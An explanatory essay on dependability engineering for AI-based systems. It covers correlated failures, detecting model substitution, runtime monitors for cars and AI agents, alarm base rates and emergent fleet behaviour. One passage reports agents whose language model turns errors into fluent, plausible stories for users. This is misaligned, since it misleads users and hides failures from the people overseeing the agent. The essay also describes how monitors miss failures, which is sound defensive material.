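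In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe aviation guidance that lets designers develop a backup less rigorously than the main component if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. When the main component uses AI, they suggest placing the strictest requirements on the backup instead. They add that the design relies on the main component to detect its own failure, which is harder for AI than for conventional software.

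In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

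Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to difficult parts of the problem, not to ambiguities in the specification.

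Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the result, and the researchers accused them of misrepresenting the work in a response titled *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had already cautioned that the experiment covered one application and short programs, and that it didn't show that multiple versions were useless.

Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between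 more accurate models, even those from different companies.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail together. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The practical consequence is clearer in another of the paper's experiments, in which one model marked other models' answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A company that adds a second model to review an agent's work may therefore get less protection than it expects.

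In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

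The researchers also took the majority result from every possible set of three programs. Even though the programs were not independent, this reduced the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 68% of the sets never failed.

The quickest way to look for correlated failures, without waiting for a million cases, is to collect 100 inputs on which one channel failed and give them to the other. With a correlation of 0.04, the second channel has a 91% chance of failing on at least two of them, compared with about 0.5% if the channels are independent. The operator should then inspect the failures by hand, because overlapping failures don't show whether the underlying fault is the same, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). The operator can also disturb whatever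 the channels share, for instance by dimming the light for two cameras or cutting the power line that feeds both.

Testing can expose dependence much more easily than it can prove independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a joint failure, or about 340,000 years.

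### Finding out that a supplier has changed a model

A customer can detect an unannounced change to a rented model by sending the same questions, with the same settings, at regular intervals. A lasting change in the answers must then come from the supplier's side. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the customer has to compare sets of answers rather than single ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations per passage from each of two sources: the service under test and a trusted copy of the model. They then counted the positions at which two continuations of the same passage matched, and computed a distance:

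distance = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within the service's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the three averages are 12, 14 and 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To see whether chance could explain it, the customer shuffles all the continuations into two new sets 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

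In simulations, the test typically detected 77% of cases in which someone had compressed a model to save costs or added a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 ran models that differed from the versions Meta had published. Such a difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because compression or a settings error can also cause it.

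*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running this test hourly would cost about $146 a year per service. The paper's own method costs 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. The researchers checked 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no confirmation of these changes, because two suppliers declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also needs access to the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace provided them.

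A model's text output alone can be enough to detect that the model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, even at the setting that should make it always choose the most likely one. A tiny change to the model usually makes it stop producing one of the two words. If the model has not changed, three answers to one such prompt would still all match 25% of the time, but they would match on all of five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

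The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a supplier's notice in its public log that requests for one Mistral model now went to an entirely different one. A dated change like this gives customers a natural experiment, in which they can compare failures before and after it to see which components relied on the old model.

Customers who buy access through a reseller may never have had the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that such checks can support a suspicion of substitution but not prove it, and that passing once does not show that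 the reseller will still be supplying the same model the following week.

A cheaper identity check repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Suppose a trusted copy picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, while the reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. If the two were the same model, chance would produce so large a gap only about once in 200 tries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines five such questions, each asked 50 times. It tests all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another. For the four models on which it measured costs, the verdict was right in more than 99.5% of audits, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

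The test also reacts to harmless changes. When the researchers kept DeepSeek Flash but added an instruction about the style or format of its answers, 99% to 100% of audits raised an alarm. An alarm therefore means that something about the service has changed, but not necessarily the model. A dishonest reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so it is sensible to vary them and mix them with ordinary requests.

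A daily check with a 5% false alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. Repeating the check with fresh answers after each alarm, and acting only if the second check also raises an alarm, cuts this to about one. After a confirmed change, the operator should record a new baseline and repeat the most important fault-injection tests, because the earlier results describe a system that contained the old model.

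## Flagging unusual decisions while the system runs

Operators can run fault-injection tests only occasionally, and only on dependencies they already suspect. The rest of the time, a monitor has to check decisions against some standard as the components make them. Engineers can write rules, have a program infer rules from past traces, or measure statistically how far a case lies from familiar ones. Each method misses some anomalies and raises false alarms that someone has to handle.

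### Written rules

Runtime verification means checking a running system against a formal rule, event by event. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that give one of three verdicts:

- **Satisfied:** the rule holds, whatever happens next.
- **Violated:** the rule has failed, whatever happens next.
- **Not yet known:** the outcome still depends on later events.

Suppose the rule is that whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, the car must be braking within half a second. If *p* stands for "a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead" and *b* for "the car is braking", the rule becomes:

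G(*p* → F≤0.5 *b*)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then", and F≤0.5 means "now or within the next 0.5 seconds". Here is the monitor's work on a short invented trace:

| Time (seconds) | Pedestrian (*p*) | Braking (*b*) | Earliest open deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No | No | None | Not yet known |
| 0.2 | Yes | No | 0.7 | Not yet known |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | None | Not yet known |
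| 2.0 | No | No | None | Not yet known |
| 2.2 | Yes | No | 2.7 | Not yet known |
| 2.5 | Yes | No | 2.7 | Not yet known |
| 2.8 | Yes | Yes | Missed | Violated |

The car brakes in time for the first pedestrian but 0.1 seconds late for the second. The check uses few computing resources because the monitor has to store only one deadline. The monitor can never return "satisfied" for this rule, since the car might still brake late for a future pedestrian. In practice, "not yet known" means that no violation has occurred so far.

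The monitor detected the missed deadline at 2.8 seconds instead of 2.7 because it checks the rule only when an event arrives. If the reports had stopped at 2.5 seconds, the verdict would have stayed at "not yet known" indefinitely. A separate timer that sends an event every tenth of a second would prevent this.

Some rules can never get a verdict from a finite record:

| Rule | Formula | Possible final verdict |
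|---|---|---|
| The car never exceeds the speed limit | G *within limit* | Violated |
| The car reaches the depot | F *at depot* | Satisfied |
| The car keeps returning to the depot for ever | G F *at depot* | None |
| The car is always back at the depot within 24 hours | G F≤24h *at depot* | Violated |

No record, however long, can show whether the third rule is satisfied or violated, because a car that has returned a thousand times may never return again, and one that has been away for a year may still come back and keep returning. Adding a time limit, as in the last row, makes violations detectable. A monitor can also be unable to decide a rule because it doesn't receive the necessary data. In one of Bollig's examples, runs with and without a fault produce identical observations, so no monitor could tell them apart.

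Written rules are easy to explain to an investigator, but somebody has to think of them first. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two monitors that check for local dangers, such as collisions, on simulated missions with a faulty planner. Neither detected any of the faults that made a mission impossible to complete, because neither tracked missed checkpoints, forbidden areas or the remaining mission budget. Adding a monitor that tracked these raised the share of successful missions from about 44% to 73%.

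Rules about the outside world also depend on the system's perception. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car that doesn't itself use AI to perceive other road users. If the pedestrian detector misses the second pedestrian in the trace, *p* stays false and the monitor reports nothing. Taking *p* from a different sensor would help, provided the two sensors don't miss the same people.

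### Rules inferred from past behaviour

An invariant is a statement that holds in every recorded run, such as "the refund is never more than £500". Engineers can write invariants themselves, or a program can mine them from traces, as Daikon does. Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing Daikon in the 1990s for conventional software. A mining program starts with templates such as "*x* lies between two values" and "event A comes before event B", fills them in with every variable and event in the traces, and deletes each candidate that a trace contradicts.

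Suppose a refund agent leaves these four traces:

| Task | Events in order | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find order, check policy, pay refund | £40 |
| 2 | Check policy, find order, pay refund | £15 |
| 3 | Find order, check policy, pay refund | £95 |
| 4 | Find order, check policy, refuse | None |

The program deletes the rule "find the order before checking the policy" because it fails on task 2. The rules it keeps include "check the policy before paying a refund" and "refunds lie between £15 and £95". If the agent later pays £60 without checking the policy, this breaks the ordering rule and raises an alarm. A correct refund of £120 would also raise an alarm, because the range rule is based on only three payments.

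More data makes accidental rules less likely. With 50 types of event, there are 2,450 possible statements of the form "A comes before B". If the events occurred in random order, about 77 of these statements would hold in all of the first five traces by chance. After 20 traces, probably none would.

Ranges cause false alarms for longer. If a miner has learned a range from 999 independent values, the next value has a 0.2% chance of falling outside it. That is tolerable for one measurement, but a monitor that checks 200 unrelated measurements on each task would raise at least one false alarm on 33% of tasks. The operator can widen the ranges or keep only those on quantities that matter for safety.

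Faults in the past traces corrupt the rules in two ways. If the refund agent skipped the policy check once during the recording, the miner deletes the correct ordering rule because that trace contradicts it. Keeping every rule that holds in at least 99% of traces would preserve the ordering rule. But a fault that is always present becomes a rule itself. In the imaginary car, positions always reach the planner about 300 milliseconds old, because the tracker always adds its 100 milliseconds. A miner would record 300 milliseconds as normal, and the monitor would first raise an alarm when an engineer removed the delay.

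Someone who knows the system should therefore read the mined rules before using them. The rule "Positions are always 300 milliseconds old" would look wrong to an engineer who had designed the planner for 200. After each software update, the operator should mine the rules again and review any that have changed.

### Statistical novelty

Images and long texts vary too much to check with simple ranges and orderings. A statistical monitor instead scores how unfamiliar each case is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

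Reconstruction error is one such score. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then redraws the image from them. Engineers train it on familiar images and expect it to redraw unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. If three pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the network redraws them as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the error is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0) / 3, or about 0.017.

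The method can fail because the network redraws unfamiliar things too well. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits other than 2, 3 and 5. It accepted 83 of 100 examples of the missing digits as familiar. They then made the middle of the network narrower and compared a classifier's labels for the original and redrawn images. This version caught all 100 unfamiliar digits but also flagged 20 of 100 familiar ones.

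Novel images are harder to detect among street scenes than among digits. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tested GANomaly, a method that compares compressed versions of the original and the redrawn image. They treated pictures containing riders, bicycles, motorcycles or trains as novel. With one way of computing the anomaly score, GANomaly flagged only 3 of 957 novel images. With the other, it flagged 53% of the novel images and 49% of the normal ones, which is little better than chance. The network had redrawn a motorcycle as accurately as everything else.

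The researchers reached 96.3% accuracy by rescaling the scores of normal and novel images separately. A monitor can't do this while the system runs, because the rescaling requires knowing which images are novel before scoring them.

Another approach measures a case's distance from known data. For each measurement, the monitor subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the typical amount of variation, then combines the results into one distance. Suppose an agent's successful tasks take 8 steps on average with a standard deviation of 2, and use 4,000 tokens on average with a standard deviation of 1,000. A task with 12 steps and 5,000 tokens is 2 standard deviations above average on steps and 1 on tokens, so its distance is √((2² + 1²) / 2), or about 1.6. The same calculation works with thousands of activations in a neural network.

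### An unfamiliar input is not a wrong decision

Operators usually want to know whether a decision was right, but a novelty score measures only how unfamiliar the input was. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions. They found that researchers who compare monitors on novelty detection may not choose the one that best rejects wrong predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction, noting that a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

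Suppose a detector trained without snow processes 10,000 images. It labels 190 of 200 snowy images correctly and mislabels 98 of the other 9,800. A perfect novelty monitor would flag all 200 snowy images. It would catch 10 of the 108 mistakes, and 95% of its alarms would be for correct decisions.

The novelty alarms can still warn the operator that the car is working in conditions for which the test results provide little evidence. The operator might then slow the car or record the scene, without assuming that the detector has made a mistake.

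### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam and colleagues developed the Connected Dependability Cage, a monitoring design for automated vehicles. It uses both stated tolerances and novelty detection, and is intended to keep a car's perception safe even when one of the AI models is wrong or the scene is unfamiliar.

Its **function monitor** checks whether the outputs of several perception models match. The models use different sensors, and each lists the type, position and size of the objects it detects. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. It ignores objects outside this zone, because sensors with different ranges would otherwise cause constant mismatches over distant objects that don't matter.

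Inside the zone, the monitor compares the lists and raises a flag if they differ by more than a tolerance derived from a hazard analysis. A voter then excludes the model whose output differs from the majority, and the car combines the output of the others. This protects against one faulty model, but not against several making the same mistake.

The **anomaly monitor** checks whether the scene resembles the training data. Aslam and colleagues list autoencoders and GANomaly as possible methods. If the scene is unfamiliar, the design switches the car to a fallback path that doesn't use machine learning. It groups points from LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, and fits simple shapes to the groups, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This provides less detail than the AI models, but may be enough for the car to continue cautiously or stop.

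A flag from either monitor also starts a recording for later analysis and retraining. If the car can't resolve the problem, a person in a control centre can change its driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive it remotely.

The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one staged scene for each:

- **Function monitor:** They placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model labelled it a truck, while the LiDAR model did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.
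- **Anomaly monitor:** A person lay on the ground in the vehicle's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers had retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

These tests show that the monitors can run on a car and react to the two situations, but they provide no detection or false alarm rates. The car had only two perception models, so a majority vote could not settle which was right, and the researchers had not yet validated the switch to the fallback path. GANomaly's poor results on street scenes are another reason to want measured error rates, especially since some of the same researchers obtained those results.

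The second test also shows that a recorded anomaly may no longer be flagged after retraining. This was fine here because the retrained model identified the person correctly. But if somebody had mislabelled the recording as "road debris", retraining could have stopped the alarm while the car still misidentified the person. An operator should therefore have a second person check the labels of flagged scenes, and keep each scene as a permanent test for later versions.

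### Predicting driving failures

SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving failures, used reconstruction error. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained it on camera images from normal simulated driving. To set the threshold, they chose an acceptable false alarm rate, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the errors in normal driving, and found the value that those errors should exceed only at that rate. The curve lets an operator set a threshold for very rare errors without having recorded many of them, but the threshold will be wrong if the curve fits the largest errors badly.

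In 72 simulations with added darkness, rain or snow, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. The false alarm rate in normal conditions was 1%. The test suited the method because the researchers caused the failures by changing the appearance of the road. The main criticism of SelfOracle, described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it uses no information from inside the network that drives the car. SelfOracle and that network share only their training images.

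A more recent comparison included collisions caused by the movements of other traffic. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator, on a highway where other vehicles cut in and at a junction without protected turns. They also built a monitor, FusionMonitor, which reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules over the latest ten frames. A frame counted as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe frames that each monitor caught at two target false alarm rates.

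| Monitor | Highway, 5% false alarms | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, from positions and speeds | 23.1 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of distance rules | 31.8 | 10.8 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6 | 8.3 | 52.5 | 23.5 |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0 | 17.6 | 76.3 | 54.3 |

FusionMonitor did best in every column, which suggests that messages between components contain warning signs that monitors using camera images or simple distance rules miss. Each check took only about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But FusionMonitor learned from examples of collisions, including 110 at the junction, and an operator of real cars would have to get most of these from a simulator. Even FusionMonitor missed more than four-fifths of unsafe highway frames at the stricter setting.

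Cheng and colleagues also counted how many collisions each monitor warned of at least once. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle warned of 97.3% of highway collisions and FusionMonitor of 81.3%. SelfOracle's result is only slightly better than chance. About 59 unsafe frames preceded each collision, so a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of flagging at least one of them.

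Requiring ten warnings in a row removes most of these chance detections. Under that rule, SelfOracle warned of 12.0% of highway collisions and FusionMonitor of 34.7%. At the junction, they warned of 44.2% and 72.1% respectively. An operator who requires consecutive warnings gets fewer false alarms but misses many real warnings and has less time to react.

### Silent failures in AI agents

Agents often fail without producing an error message. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 such silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security-related tasks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied one personal-assistant system in daily use that had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks. People reading the output found about 70% of its silent failures, while the automatic checks kept passing during most of them. In the cases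 Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into a fluent, plausible story for the user.

Signals that take little compute to extract from the trace can reveal when agents have stopped making progress. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a team with an orchestrator, a search agent and an agent that runs code. The paper's monitor flagged repeated actions, searches that added no new information, several tool failures in a row, and heavy resource use with little progress. In one failed run, the orchestrator repeatedly sent the search agent to open the same pages about a poem.

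The team attempted 165 question-answering tasks. The counts below combine the paper's figures for all three difficulty levels.

| | Warned | Not warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| Usable answer | 27 | 71 | 98 |

The monitor caught 84% of the failures and wrongly flagged 28% of the other runs. Failed runs with a warning used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after it, so stopping or redirecting them could save a lot of computation. But stopping every run at its first warning would also have lost 27 usable answers, so Li and colleagues recommend using warnings to change the search strategy or trigger a closer check.

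Only 12 of 30 usable answers were correct when the researchers had a language model mark them against the reference answers. The signals can reveal that a team is stuck, but they can miss a team that is moving efficiently towards a wrong answer.

High accuracy figures for agent monitors can depend on what the researchers counted as an anomaly. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reached 98% accuracy on traces from a stock-market assistant. They labelled a trace anomalous if it contained an error, left the expected path, or called any agent or tool more than once. The number of calls was among the most useful inputs to their monitor, which had partly relearned the labelling rule. It missed 13 of 438 anomalies in the test set, mostly short traces in which the agents took a wrong path without errors or repeated calls. These resemble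 the failures that the people in Wu's study had to find by reading the output.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several signals on airline and retail customer-service tasks, where most failures were cases of an agent giving up early. They measured the probability that a monitor would score a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

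| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations from those in successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps worked surprisingly well, though better for airline tasks than for retail ones. The language model acting as judge classified 99% of runs as failures. *TrajAD* (2026) also reports that general-purpose models perform poorly at recognising abnormal agent runs, and that a specially trained checker does better.

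The activation signal remained useful when about 30% of the runs in its "normal" reference set were unlabelled failures, so past faults don't always ruin a statistical baseline. But the signal scored only 0.624 on failures without a tool error. A company that rents its model can't read the activations and would have to start with step counts and text.

Text monitors can themselves have hidden dependencies. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced only the language model that played the customer, the text signal fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation signal changed little. An operator should therefore recheck a text monitor's error rates when the mix of users changes, even if the agent stays the same.

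### What rare anomalies do to the numbers

The same monitor can be useful in a test and nearly useless in service, because anomalies are usually much rarer in service. Suppose 10 of a million decisions are anomalous. A monitor catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal decisions:

- It catches 0.9 × 10 = 9 anomalies.
- It raises 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.
- Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9%.

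In general, if anomalies make up a share *r* of all decisions, and the monitor catches a share *c* of them and has a false alarm rate *f*, then:

share of alarms that are real = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

In Li and colleagues' test, 41% of runs failed, and about two-thirds of the runs that triggered a warning were real failures. If only 5% of runs failed and the monitor worked equally well, 14% of the runs that triggered a warning would be real failures. Naagarajan and Streif report the same drop for their activation monitor. At a 10% false alarm rate, 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

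**Setting the threshold.** In the example with a million decisions, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009% for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but usually also means catching fewer anomalies. If the operator raised the threshold until the false alarm rate was 0.001% and the monitor caught only half the anomalies, it would give about 10 false alarms and 5 real ones, and miss the other 5 anomalies. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.001%, the operator needs about 300,000 normal decisions without a false alarm.

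Reviewing alarms can be worthwhile even when few of them are real. If it costs £2 to review an alarm and catching an anomaly saves £1,000, then reviewing all 1,009 alarms costs about £2,000 and saves £9,000 by catching nine anomalies. At these prices, an alarm is worth reviewing if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. The operator should stop lowering the threshold once the additional alarms have less than that chance of being real, even if the average for all alarms is higher.

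A second, slower program can examine only the flagged decisions. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 8 real alarms and 20 false ones remain, so more than a quarter are now real. But the two stages together miss about 2 of the 10 anomalies, instead of 1.

The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. A program that reads the same camera images may repeat the first monitor's mistakes. If it kept 30% of the false alarms, 300 would remain. For a car, the second check might compare the camera's output with LiDAR data. For the refund agent, it could look up the payment in the bank's records, which the agent cannot edit.

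If the million decisions take place in one day and each alarm takes a person three minutes to review, reviewing 1,009 alarms takes about 50 hours. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the operator needs nine reviewers. They would see about 111 false alarms for each of the nine real anomalies, and might start dismissing alarms without looking properly. With the better second check, one person could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 28 alarms and finish in under five hours.

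False alarms also tend to repeat. If the 1,000 come from 40 recurring situations, such as reflections in the same shop window, reviewers can review them in groups. But they should not permanently suppress a whole group after checking a few examples, because a real anomaly may later occur in the same place. A sudden rise in alarms across many components can also be a warning, even if each alarm looks harmless.

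People cannot review a decision that a car has to act on within a second, so the car needs an automatic response. But 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops could cause more harm than the nine anomalies. The operator can instead set several thresholds. A low score might only start a recording, and a higher one might make the car slow down. The car would stop only for the highest scores, and only if another sensor confirmed them.

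## Detecting behaviour that arises from many components together

During the San Francisco blackout, stalled robotaxis blocked one another although each car was working as designed. To notice such problems, an operator needs to measure the whole group and estimate what those measurements would be if its members did not affect each other.

### What counts as emergent

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby distinguishes resultant properties, which follow plainly from the parts, from emergent ones, which need a new description. The weight of a fleet of cars is resultant because it is the sum of the cars' weights, whereas temperature is emergent because a gas has a temperature but a single atom does not.

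Mogul applied the idea to computer systems in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006). He described emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that is hard to predict from the components, and called for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce the harmful kind. According to a set of student reviews, *11/3 Reviews* (Gomez, 2009), one of his examples was the Ethernet capture effect, in which two computers both follow a rule meant to share a cable fairly. When they try to send at once, each waits for a random time and tries again. The one that succeeds goes back to short waits, while the other has to choose from longer ones, so the first can keep the cable to itself for a long time.

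Critics often object that "emergent" only means "not foreseen", so a behaviour stops being emergent once somebody explains it. Gomez argued that software has an architect who can see the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building a buggy system. Rushby partly agrees, and suspects that most emergent misbehaviour is merely unexpected.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define a behaviour as emergent if explaining it requires concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts, regardless of what the observer knows. Their example is deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other forever. Computer scientists explained deadlock around 1970 and students now learn to prevent it, but it is still emergent under this definition because it takes at least two programs.

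This answers the objection, although people can disagree about which concepts are new. For instance, Kopetz and colleagues treat halting forever as a concept that does not apply to a single program, but a faulty program can also hang by itself.

The earlier definition, behaviour that appears only when components interact, is more practical for monitoring. An operator can test for such behaviour by running each component separately under the same load or, if that isn't possible, by comparing the group's records with what independent components would have produced. Neither test depends on whether anyone foresaw the behaviour. The second can only establish that the components are not independent, so the operator still has to rule out a shared cause, such as bad weather.

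### Five forms and their signatures

| Form | Example | Signature in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised action | Network routers that send updates at regular intervals drift into sending them all at once | Bursts of messages separated by quiet gaps |
| Oscillation | Agents that all correct the same error in the same way overshoot, then undershoot | The group's error keeps changing sign |
| Mutual blocking | Two programs each hold something the other needs | A closed loop of components waiting for each other |
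| Cascade | Delayed messages get sent again, which delays others | Attempts rise while completed deliveries do not |
| Tacit coordination | Competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement | Sellers match price cuts at once, and margins rise |

Kopetz and colleagues illustrate mutual blocking with a seat-reservation system. One type of program locks the payment record and then the seat, and another locks the seat and then the payment record. Programs of either type can run indefinitely if the other type is absent. If one of each starts at almost the same moment, each may take its first lock and then wait forever for the lock the other holds. An operator can detect this by recording what each component holds and what it is waiting for, then searching for loops of components waiting for one another.

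They also describe how a single fault in a factory can set off a cascade of alarm messages. Suppose a channel carries 100 messages a second, and a fault triggers 300 alarms at once. Each sender repeats its alarm every second until it receives an acknowledgement. After one second, 200 alarms are still waiting, so their senders repeat them. After two seconds, 100 are still waiting, and their senders repeat them again. The channel then has to carry 600 messages instead of 300, which takes six seconds instead of three. Most new alarms that arrive during this time will also wait long enough to be repeated.

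In the stock market cascade of 6 May 2010, known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Kopetz and colleagues report that investigators could not reconstruct the crash because they had no detailed record of the order of events and no access to the trading programs' specifications. They recommend an independent monitor that tracks the state of the whole system without modelling how the parts work. They believe such a monitor could have prevented the crash by halting trading within a millisecond. This seems optimistic, since the monitor would have needed a way to distinguish the start of a crash from an ordinary fall in prices, and they did not test one.

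### Comparing a total with what independence predicts

The best starting point is to measure quantities that exist only for the whole group. Rushby's example is a collision, a concept that applies to a car but not to its brake or steering component alone. For a fleet, these quantities include the number of vehicles stopped at once and the longest line of vehicles waiting for each other. For a team of agents, the operator might record how many tasks the team finishes per hour, or how often two agents edit the same file within a minute.

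The operator can then check whether a total varies more than it would if the components were independent. Suppose *n* vehicles are each stopped for a share *p* of the time, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the number stopped is:

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For 800 vehicles that are each stopped 2% of the time, the results are:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 |
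|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| Chance that 40 or more are stopped | Less than 1 in a million | About 1 in 20 |

The last figure assumes that the correlation comes from a stopping rate that rises and falls for the whole fleet (a beta-binomial model).

A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to detect in any one pair of vehicles. When one is stopped, the chance that the other is stopped rises only from 2% to 3%, and an operator would need about 40,000 independent readings of the pair for the correlation to reach two standard errors. The correlation still has a large effect on the total number of stopped vehicles, because 800 vehicles form 319,600 pairs.

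The operator tests for dependence by dividing the observed variance by the variance expected under independence. Here the ratio is about 9. If the components were independent, the ratio from 20 independent readings would exceed 1.6 only 5% of the time, so 9 is clear evidence of dependence.

The ratio can also fall below 1, which means the vehicles stop together less often than they would by chance. They may be taking turns at something, such as a charging point. This could be good design or an undocumented dependency.

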